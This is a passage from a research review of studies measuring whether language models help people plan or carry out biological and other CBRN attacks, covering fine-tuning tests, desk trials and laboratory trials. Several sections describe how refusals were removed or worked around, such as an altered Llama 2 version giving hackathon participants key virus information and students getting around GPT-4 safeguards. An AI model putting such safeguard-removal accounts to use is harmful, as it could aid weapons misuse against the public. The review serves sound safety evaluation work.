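They also say a real attacker might do better than they did, because their own training data was fairly small and incomplete, their tools were simple, and they did not try to put back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out. So their result is the worst that one well-equipped team achieved, and worse may be possible. They applied the extra training only to the 120-billion-parameter model, which needs a data-centre card with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model, which more people can run at home, is probably less capable, but they did not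 measure its worst case.

Refusals also hide dangerous capability in models other than gpt-oss. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 405 billion parameters with and without their safeguards, and found that this hidden capability grew with model size.

### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked outside experts to review its method before the release, including METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR worked from an early draft of the study and from results for o4-mini. It did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days.

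METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, because it was the only one of the four biology tests OpenAI used at the time on which o3 still fell short of the experts. A mistake in that test could therefore have affected the whole judgement. An earlier version had in fact overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models.

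OpenAI also added training data that was closer to ProtocolQA, showed how scores changed with more attempts, described the imagined attacker more clearly and reported more about refusals. METR counted these five urgent recommendations as implemented. According to METR, OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR's table adds up to eight. OpenAI's model card says that the outside reviewers made 22 recommendations in total and that OpenAI acted on 11.

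METR's remaining urgent recommendation, and the most important, was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, such as which expert scores it would have to exceed. OpenAI answered that it reaches these decisions through a holistic process. It later said that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore check much of how OpenAI produced the scores, but not whether the scores justified classifying gpt-oss as below High.

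The review was also less independent than an academic one. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR removed a reference to the confidential draft at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions did not change.

### How the evidence ages

The gpt-oss study compared one model with others available in the summer of 2025. Its conclusion about added risk was a conclusion about that moment, and it provides no evidence about open-weight models released later. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, shows how quickly the comparison became outdated:

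| Model | Release | Index score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (closed) | April 2025 | 147.3 | 144.2 to 154.3 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2 to 148.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 140.8 | 135.3 to 148.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1 to 154.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 |

Less than six months after the release of gpt-oss, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on the index than o3, the closed model that was OpenAI's main reference point. Their score ranges overlap, so the two may have been about equal. Three months later, Kimi K2.6 was further ahead. The index measures general ability rather than knowledge of weapons, but the scores are still a good reason not to apply the 2025 finding to these models. The cybersecurity results may be the most out of date, since gpt-oss failed mostly because of poor planning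 and tool use, which developers have worked hard to improve.

Like the *International AI Safety Report*, Wallace and colleagues warned that small increases in risk can add up, and they argued that developers should also consider absolute risk. Reflection AI's 2026 assessment of Beam shows how the standard for comparison shifts as existing models improve. The company rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", its term for a small effect, partly because Beam's abilities were within the range of existing open-weight models. By then, that range included models that scored more than twice as high as experts on virology questions. The reasoning may be sound for Beam alone, since withholding one model does little when similar ones are available, but it cannot show that the shared level of ability is safe.

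The lag between open and closed models indicates how soon an ability that a provider now filters may become available without filters. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for January to late May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap in ability was 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months.

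The method favors open-weight models because it counts a statistical near-tie as catching up. If the open-weight model has to score higher outright, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI adds that the true gap may be larger, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading companies do not always release their best models. The lag in biology or hacking may also differ from this average over many subjects.

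## Desk trials with people

In a desk trial, people with and without a language model answer questions or write plans, and researchers compare the results. Nobody handles dangerous materials. Unlike a test that only prompts the model, a desk trial can show whether the model improves people's work.

### How the design rules out other explanations

If people choose for themselves whether to use a chatbot, those who use it may write better plans than those who don't because they were already more able or more motivated. Random assignment prevents this self-selection, but the groups can still differ by chance, and in a small trial those differences can be large.

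An internet-only group shows how far people would have got with just a search engine. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio and university researchers, this group had to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI answers that search engines now include. Giving both groups the same amount of time ensures that neither does better because it worked for longer.

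In blinded grading, the experts who score the work don't know which group produced it, so that their opinion of AI doesn't affect the scores. But graders might guess the group from the length of the responses. In the 2026 trial, free-text responses averaged 92 words for participants with models and 41 for the others. Participants always know whether they have a model, because there is no placebo for one, and expecting help may change how they work.

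Finally, researchers should choose a single main measure of success before they see the results. If a model makes no difference and researchers compare the groups on 20 independent measures, each at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Alternatively, researchers can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 results would have to be significant at the 0.25% level. This correction makes real effects easier to miss.

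### The RAND trial

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports one of the first trials with a control group, using models from summer 2023. Twelve teams, each of three researchers recruited by RAND, played attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a model, either "LLM A" or "LLM B". The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan.

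Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans for feasibility from 1 to 9, discussed their disagreements and then scored them again. The main measure combined the two kinds of feasibility:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

A plan that scores 9 on one and 1 on the other gets 3 rather than the ordinary average of 5, because an attack needs both.

The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with models 3.30, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.64). But with only 12 teams, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the trial could not rule out a modest benefit. The experts rated none of the plans satisfactory.

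The people in a team seemed to matter more than the model. Mouton and colleagues added three teams with different backgrounds, all of which had a model. Two teams with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25. A team with extensive experience with language models scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. From its chat logs, it appeared that the members had done well by reading the scientific literature carefully, and that their skill with models had made no difference. Fewer experts scored this team's plan, and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

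### The OpenAI trial

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. The experts had PhDs and laboratory experience, and the students had taken at least one university course in biology. Everyone could use the internet, and OpenAI also gave a randomly chosen half of each group access to GPT-4. Participants worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage from the initial idea to release, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Graders who didn't know who had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10.

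| Average gain with GPT-4 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 points | 0.25 points |
| Completeness | 0.82 points | 0.41 points |

None of these gains was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold the more comparisons a study makes. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that. OpenAI also argues that methods designed to avoid false alarms suit this subject poorly, because missing a real danger could be much worse.

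That argument is sound, and the trial was too small to detect anything but a large effect. With 25 people in each group, even a single one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.7 standard deviations. The results are better read as weak evidence of a small benefit than as evidence of none. Writing style may also explain part of the gain in completeness, since a model writes long answers while a person may find a detail and not bother to record it.

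Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that both trials had too many limitations to be conclusive and were more useful as guides for future research.

### What refusals did to the participants

Both early trials included models that refused some requests, which makes their results harder to apply to a local model. In the RAND trial, LLM A refused many detailed questions, particularly about biology, and its users went back to searching the internet. They scored close to the internet-only teams, which is consistent with the model giving little help.

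LLM B was more willing to talk about an attack, but its users had to spend time getting past its safeguards and checking what it told them. Teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower than the internet-only teams, though this difference could easily be due to chance. One of these teams reported getting the information it needed from the model, but its plan scored lowest of the 12 main teams. Users can therefore misjudge how much a model helped them.

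In the OpenAI trial, the experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the ordinary version and spent noticeable time trying to work around its safeguards. A search for typical refusal phrases, which also caught a few technical errors, found them in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. The experts gained more from the model, but this doesn't show how much the refusals mattered, because the experts also knew more biology and asked more detailed questions. OpenAI would have needed a group of experts using the ordinary version to isolate the effect of refusals.

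Like the experts, someone with an altered copy of a local model can avoid refusals. A trial with a model that refuses may therefore find no uplift, even if the same model would help people once its refusal training was removed.

Trials of open-weight models are rare. At a hackathon in 2023, participants made openly malicious requests to two versions of Llama 2 70B about obtaining a dangerous virus. The ordinary version usually refused, while an altered version gave some participants nearly all the key information. This comparison shows the effect of removing the refusals, but it doesn't measure uplift because it had no internet-only group. Meta assessed whether Llama 4 would help people develop such weapons but published no results.

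### Novices on eight sets of biology tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested much stronger models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants could use several models together and compare their answers. The eight sets of tasks ranged from multiple-choice questions to programming. Participants had up to 90 minutes per question in four of the sets and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

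The trial had 57 participants, whom the researchers classed as biology novices. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, worked through the six sets of written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without models, so this part compared each person's results under both conditions but was not randomised. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models, usually on one long task each.

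The headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer instead of the success rates themselves:

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here p₀ is the accuracy without models and p₁ the accuracy with them. Overall accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with models got roughly three and a half times as many answers right, though most of their answers were wrong. The effect is still large, and the interval makes chance a very unlikely explanation.

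The results varied between tasks:

| Task set | Novices with models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | novices without models 5.1%; experts 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | novices without models 10.4%; experts 31.0%; average model alone 41.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | experts 32.5%; models alone 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench, on practical research skills | 42.2% | models alone 60.5% |
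| Humanity's Last Exam, on many subjects | 27.8% | average model alone 10.7%; best model alone 21.1% |
| Programming task on gene fragments | 77.8% | novices without models 16.7% |
| Long virology task | 53.4% | novices without models 58.2% |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but they had up to 90 minutes for each question on tests where the experts had 15 to 30. The result shows that, on written questions, a novice with a model can match an expert who has less time. It doesn't show that the novice could match an expert at work.

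On most of the tests, the best model alone did better than the novices using models. The novices sometimes rejected correct answers or failed to get the best answers the models could give, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. On questions like these, the person often limited the result, so the average novice's score understates what someone more skilled could achieve with the same models.

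Novices with models did no better than the others on the long virology task. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find the right source, and they suspect this removed much of the model's advantage. That is plausible, and it would mean that much of the help was in finding and selecting public information. The task's instructions also left out a required section, so the researchers dropped three of the ten marking criteria for one part.

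The models also made people more confident. When participants said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time with models and 35% without. Those with models judged their own answers better, but they were still wrong more than half the time when they felt certain.

The researchers report that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, and they conclude that the safeguards hardly hinder misuse. The evidence for this conclusion is weak, because models seldom refuse questions of this kind. The figure also comes from software that classified the participants' comments. The same software recorded model refusals for 22% of the participants who had no models, so its classifications are not very reliable.

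The results also may not apply to novices in general. Most people who took the written tests were staff the researchers paid by the hour, and some participants had tested language models before. The models were mostly leading closed ones from 2025, but several large open-weight models now score well above experts on revised versions of the same biology tests. An open-weight model might therefore give novices similar help today, at least if they have access to data-centre hardware.

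### A threshold for four kinds of weapon

A statistically significant improvement can be too small to matter. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tried to define in advance how large an improvement must be to matter. They work at Amazon and at Nemesys Insights, whose experts on CBRN weapons helped write the criteria. They tested an unnamed model before its release. It was presumably Amazon's own, since they could change its training afterwards.

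The trial covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon and had 527 participants, far more than any earlier desk trial described here. (The group sizes in the paper add up to 531.) For the chemical, biological and radiological parts, participants had to have taken at least one relevant university course but not finished a degree in the subject. The nuclear part had no minimum coursework requirement. Each participant wrote a plan for a fictional attacker with a fixed budget, and 67 experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

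Participants belonged to one of three groups:

- The first planned for a day with only the internet, then returned for a second day to revise the plan with the model.
- The second planned for one day with only the internet.
- The third planned for one day with the model.

The trial can therefore measure two kinds of help. Comparing the third group's work with the other two groups' first-day work shows whether the model helps people create a plan. Comparing the first group's work on the two days shows whether it helps them improve one. The second comparison has a serious weakness because nobody revised a plan without the model. The revisions took up to four more hours, so some of the improvement may be due to the extra time.

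Gupta and colleagues call the study a randomised trial, but the only assignment method they describe is an attempt to balance the groups' experience with language models.

#### How the threshold works

The main test is whether the model improved any of the scores, such as the accuracy of one stage of the plan. The improvement must be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and at least 10% of the range of the scale, both for creating a plan and for revising one. Because the rule is strict, a result below the threshold doesn't rule out an effect. The RAND trial could not have supported a rule this strict, since it could not rule out a gain of about 0.8 points, a tenth of the range of its 9-point scale.

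Three further tests use only the plans and conversations of people who had the model. At least 10% of the plans must contain instruction that experts consider as good as an expert's. At least 70% must involve a conversation with technical instructions, which software identifies from keywords. The graders' average estimate of a plan's chance of success must also exceed a rate taken from historical plots. The researchers conclude that a model provides uplift only if it passes all the tests.

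#### Results by weapon type

The keyword test hardly separated the weapon types, with results of 96% to 98% for all four. The other results were as follows, with the historical thresholds in brackets:

| Weapon type | Passed the main test | Plans with expert-level instruction | Estimated chance of delivery | Estimated chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | no | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
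| Biological | no | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | no | 26% | 8% (17%) | not part of the task |

Only the radiological results passed every test, but the chemical results are just as informative for judging local models. More than two-thirds of the chemical plans contained instructions that the graders considered expert-level, yet the model did not improve the plans enough to pass the main test. A tester who looked only at the plans could have wrongly taken their quality as evidence of uplift.

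The thresholds taken from history are less convincing than the main test. The 7% for radiological weapons comes from three uses in 42 plots, which is compatible with a true rate from about 2.5% to 19%. The model-assisted plans scored above that range, but an expert's opinion of a plan isn't directly comparable to the share of real plots that led to an attack. The tests based on these thresholds also don't compare the plans with ones written without the model, so by themselves they can't show that the model helped.

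The graders also disagreed with one another. For the biological plans, the scientific experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, while the experts on terrorism and security put it at 19.6%. Gupta and colleagues use whichever estimate is lower. If they had used the average of the two, about 11%, the biological plans would have exceeded the 4% threshold for mass casualties but still failed the main test and the delivery test.

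Amazon then added safety training and updated the model's content filter. When the researchers repeated the tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Neither safeguard would reliably protect an open-weight release.

### Anthropic's trials and the trouble with ratios

Anthropic runs planning trials before it releases its models. In a review of earlier studies, Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts, which found no significant uplift. In 2025, people who used Claude Opus 4 for biological planning scored 2.53 times as high as those without a model, and people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter protections as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons.

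These ratios are imprecise because each group had only 8 to 10 people. Suppose nine people without a model average 20%, nine with one average 50%, and scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 15 points. The ratio would be 2.5, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 4.2. The difference between 2.53 and 1.70 could therefore easily be due to chance.

Later trials tested experts. In one, PhD-level biologists scored 1.97 times as high on a virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview with 33 PhD-level biologists, scores averaged 0.64 with a model and 0.37 without one. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

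The ratio in the Mythos Preview trial is about 1.7, well below the 2.53 for Opus 4, although Mythos Preview is a much more capable model. The lower ratio doesn't mean that Mythos Preview helps people less, because the participants were different and experts start from a higher score, which limits how far the ratio can rise. If the maximum score is 1 and people without a model average 0.37, perfect scores would give a ratio of only 2.7.

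The ratio also depends on the marking scheme. If scores rise from 20% to 50%, the ratio is 2.5. If a more generous scheme gave everyone another 20 points, the same work would score 40% and 70%, and the ratio would fall to 1.75.

The 4.16 from the novice trial is an odds ratio, which is yet another kind of measure. It would raise a success rate of 5% to about 18%, but a rate of 50% only to about 81%, which is 1.6 times the original. Listing 4.16, 2.53 and 1.97 together as though they measured the same thing therefore gives a false impression of which model helps most. Comparing models properly requires the same tasks, similar participants and the same marking scheme. Publishing both groups' scores also helps, because readers can then see the absolute gain.

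### What a graded plan leaves untested

A high score for a plan means that experts expect it to work. For ethical reasons, nobody carries out the plan to check whether they are right. Gupta and colleagues accept that this is a basic limitation of their study.

Graders were instructed to judge each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, so the score for a stage does not reflect the chance that an earlier one would fail. They could also give a fairly high mark for completeness to a plan in short bullet points if they were confident that the writer could have filled in the details with more time. This is reasonable for a six-hour session, but it gives participants credit for knowledge and skill they have not shown. The overall estimates of success take all the stages into account, but they still depend on the grader's judgement.

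A plan also can't show what its writer would do when something goes wrong. Someone doing the work has to notice that a step has failed, identify the cause and try again, often using skills that can't be learned from a document. A model might help by answering questions as they arise, and a desk trial would then understate its value. Or it might give confident advice that a novice can't check, and a plan that looks good on paper would fail at the first practical step. So far, laboratory trials in which novices do the work themselves have had less dramatic results than tests with written questions.

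Desk trials can also miss help because a real attacker might have months instead of hours, and could keep returning to a local model with new problems. But participants in these trials were given a goal, a deadline and a structure for the plan, which a real attacker would have to provide without help. In the Amazon trial, they were also told which weapon and target to plan for, and a member of staff checked that they had completed every part. The trial can't show how many people would have given up before producing anything worth grading.

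## Laboratory trials with people

In a laboratory trial, people with and without a language model carry out physical procedures, and researchers test what they produce. The procedures are harmless but require some of the same skills as dangerous work.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of this kind from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 had only the internet. The other 77 also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

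The models were closed, but they ran without their providers' safety filters, so they were more like a local model than a public chatbot.

Participants had five tasks. The first was practising accurate measurement with a pipette. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Together these stand in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The last task was measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Participants knew the goal of each task but had no instructions, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked.

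The internet-only group could use search engines, textbooks and YouTube, and could read online forums but not post on them. Software blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Four people in this group still reported occasional use of AI, but leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Hong and colleagues decided in advance that their main measure would be whether a participant completed all three core tasks. After the trial, they lowered the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original figure because the supplied materials had made the target too hard to reach. They did this before they knew who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new figure to favour either group.

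The participants were novices at laboratory work, but they were not typical members of the public. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They averaged about 115 on a test of nonverbal reasoning at the end of the trial, compared with a general average of 100. Those with higher scores were more likely to succeed at growing cells.

### Completion and progress

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with internet access only (6.6%). The internet-only group's completion rate was 1.4 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.9 points higher to 6.9 points lower. Two more successes in the group with models would have given it the higher rate.

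Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task, and the paper by Hong and colleagues gives the ratios:

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
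| Producing virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. The evidence is strongest for growing cells, where 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), even though Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit and is easier to pass. Participants with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average.

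The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%). This comparison is less reliable because access to a model could have affected who kept attending, and because the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. They therefore slightly overstate the evidence when they say that models improved performance at growing cells.

The same people tended to succeed at several tasks. If success at each core task had been independent, about 0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12, or 1.2%, of the internet-only group would have completed all three, but more than five times that share did. A few unusually capable people therefore accounted for the main result, and random assignment could easily have put one or two more of them in either group.

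Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any benefit. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main measure, but it uses much more of the data.

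They also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. The group with models had a larger share of people reach each step, except the final step of molecular cloning. This is weaker evidence of a benefit than 21 separate tests would be, because somebody who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. A group that gets more people started can therefore stay ahead at every later step. An analysis that accounted for this put the probability of a benefit between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

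### What the trial could detect

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the success rate without models and p₁ is the rate with them. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If models doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, detecting the change would take about 320 people per group. The one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used would need about 250 per group, more than three times as many as they had.

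The researchers had expected far more people to succeed. Based on earlier simulations, they assumed completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, so 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. With the completion rate they saw in the internet-only group, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

"No significant effect" therefore doesn't mean that the models didn't help. Doubling the success rate would be important, since one more person would succeed for every 15 who tried. But the trial is good evidence against a very large effect. A gain of 15 percentage points in completing the core tasks is well outside the confidence interval, and the combined estimate makes an average gain of more than 2.6 times on a typical task unlikely.

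### Where participants got stuck

The chat logs suggest that the models' usefulness depended on the task. People growing cells got workable step-by-step instructions. People doing molecular cloning needed the models to analyse DNA sequences and recommend particular fragments and materials, and the models often got these wrong. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than those without, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

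Participants sent the models 23 prompts a day on average, but 40 percent never uploaded an image. A photograph might have helped a model identify unfamiliar equipment or unhealthy cells. All participants had taken a four-hour course in using language models before the trial, so a short general introduction may not be enough to teach people to use all of a model's features.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people who had one became less convinced that it did. An observer's impression of a chatbot's usefulness is therefore a poor substitute for measuring it.

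### A ten-person pilot

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico ran a much smaller trial, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Each person spent about three days trying to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, and the researchers used an instrument to check whether each attempt had succeeded.

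On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If the model had made no difference, random assignment would still have put at least three of the four successes in the group with the model about 26% of the time. With groups of five, a difference is statistically significant only if one group has at least four more successes than the other.

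After a second attempt, four of five had succeeded with the model. The paper gives three of five for the internet-only group, but it reports only two successes, one on each attempt. Experts also helped participants who were stuck, so the results do not show what novices could do alone.

The most useful findings came from watching people work. In preparatory sessions, volunteers using a version of ChatGPT that could handle sound and video repeatedly got instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers saw less of this with o1, but participants complained that its answers were too long and slowed them down. A text comparison could have missed both problems, because an instruction can sound reasonable even when it doesn't match the equipment.

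The researchers argue that participants and outcomes vary too much for significance tests, so they prefer detailed description. The Active Site trial partly supports this argument, since its main measure was not very informative, while its chat logs and step-by-step records helped explain what went wrong. But only a large randomised comparison could provide good evidence against a very large effect, and five people per group are too few for that.

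The pilot's researchers also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because a task that everyone can already complete leaves no room for improvement. The Active Site trial shows that a task can also be too hard. If nearly everyone in both groups fails, even a large relative improvement can be impossible to detect.

### Why people gained more at the desk

In the desk trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, models multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16. If they had multiplied the odds of completing Active Site's core tasks by the same amount, 17 or 18 people in the group with models (about 23%) would have succeeded, instead of four. Even the low end of the desk trial's interval implies about 16%, which is outside the range consistent with the laboratory trial's results. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. Weaker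 models do not explain it either, because participants in both trials had o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), which compares the two trials, calls them the most rigorous attempts so far to study this risk experimentally.

A lack of hands-on skill may explain why so few people finished, but it does not explain which tasks the models helped with. A model can describe how to handle cells without contaminating them, but a person still has to do it, and a video may teach this better than text. If this were the whole explanation, models should have helped least with the most manual work. Yet the clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Models helped least with molecular cloning, where choosing the right sequences and materials was a large part of the difficulty.

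Poor questioning is another possible explanation. Experts write the questions in desk tests and include relevant details and technical terms, while a novice at a bench has to notice that something is wrong and work out what to ask. The desk trial partly supports this explanation, because its participants often scored lower than the same models did alone. In the laboratory, however, people who used the models more or uploaded more images were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. That comparison is weak because people may use a model more when they are struggling. A better test would randomly assign some participants to much more thorough training.

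Model errors are the explanation with the best direct evidence, at least for molecular cloning. A wrong answer in a written test affects only one question, but a wrong sequence can ruin the work that follows it. Small gains at several steps can multiply into a large overall gain, but a single step where the model gives no help, or bad advice, can cancel much of it. The Active Site results fit this explanation. Fourteen people with models and nine without produced virus, but only four of the 14 also completed the other core tasks, compared with five of the nine.

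The choice of task also matters. Models gave no advantage on the desk trial's long virology task, which involved no physical work and for which participants already had the key scientific paper. Active Site's internet-only group had eight weeks to find good sources. Models may help most when people have little time and do not know where to look. This would also explain why people with models grew cells sooner, even though over half of the internet-only group eventually succeeded. Neither trial tested this directly by giving people the same task with different deadlines.

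### Who should take part

A real attempt would differ from the trial in ways that could make success more or less likely. Active Site provided a working laboratory and all the materials, and simplified the cloning task. It also supplied the DNA for the virus task, so participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. An attacker would have none of this help, but could take longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask people for advice, all of which the trial prohibited. METR, one of whose researchers helped to lead the trial, suggests that the trial may also have understated what models can do, because people need time to learn to use them and outside developers need time to build tools around them.

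A more basic dispute is whether novices are the right people to study. Critics argue that trained people will benefit first, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. A model may help people with some training for months or years before it can guide a beginner through a difficult procedure. Past attackers also had relevant expertise. Aum Shinrikyo's members included trained scientists, and the FBI concluded that a government biodefence researcher had carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

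Novices are worth studying because there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would try to cause mass casualties. A country with 300 million people and 200,000 biology PhDs would then have 300 potential attackers in the general population and an average of 0.2 with a PhD, a ratio of 1,500 to one. Even if a specialist gained about 67 times as much from a model as a novice did, as in the earlier invented example, novices would still account for most of the additional successes. The conclusion would change if specialists were more likely to try, or if their attacks did much more harm.

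Trials with novices can show whether a very large group has gained a new ability, but they are a poor early warning. Trials with trained people would give earlier notice, and METR wants researchers to begin piloting them now. These trials are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and differ greatly in experience. Researchers could have each expert do one task with a model and a similar task without it, in random order, and compare that person's two results. This design works only if the tasks are equally difficult and the first doesn't teach the expert how to do the second.

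Nobody appears to have published a controlled laboratory trial of language models with experts. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports a spring 2026 survey in which only 1% of 300 industry leaders saw AI delivering value in laboratory work, compared with 54% for regulatory submissions and reporting. This is weak evidence that experts gain little from AI in the laboratory. The published shares add up to less than 100%, so respondents may have had to choose a single area, and the survey recorded managers' opinions rather than measuring what scientists can do.

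### Cost and timing

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and needed four people's full attention for more than a year. Two written biology tests, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million respectively. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial with 320 people per group would cost about $8 million. METR considers a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can organise such a trial, a bigger obstacle than money.

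Timing is harder to fix, because companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, and participants could use GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, nearly six months after the last session. By then, according to Hindustan Times, the latest models scored 55% to 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 43.8% for o3.

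METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. The proposal assumes that a company can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. METR acknowledges that this assumption fails for irreversible releases, which include those of open-weight models.

Testing closed models first could give some warning about later open-weight ones, but probably not enough. Open-weight models have recently lagged closed ones by an average of four months, which is less than the time between the trial's last session and its publication. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that slightly outscored o3 on Epoch AI's general index, came out a month before the trial's results.

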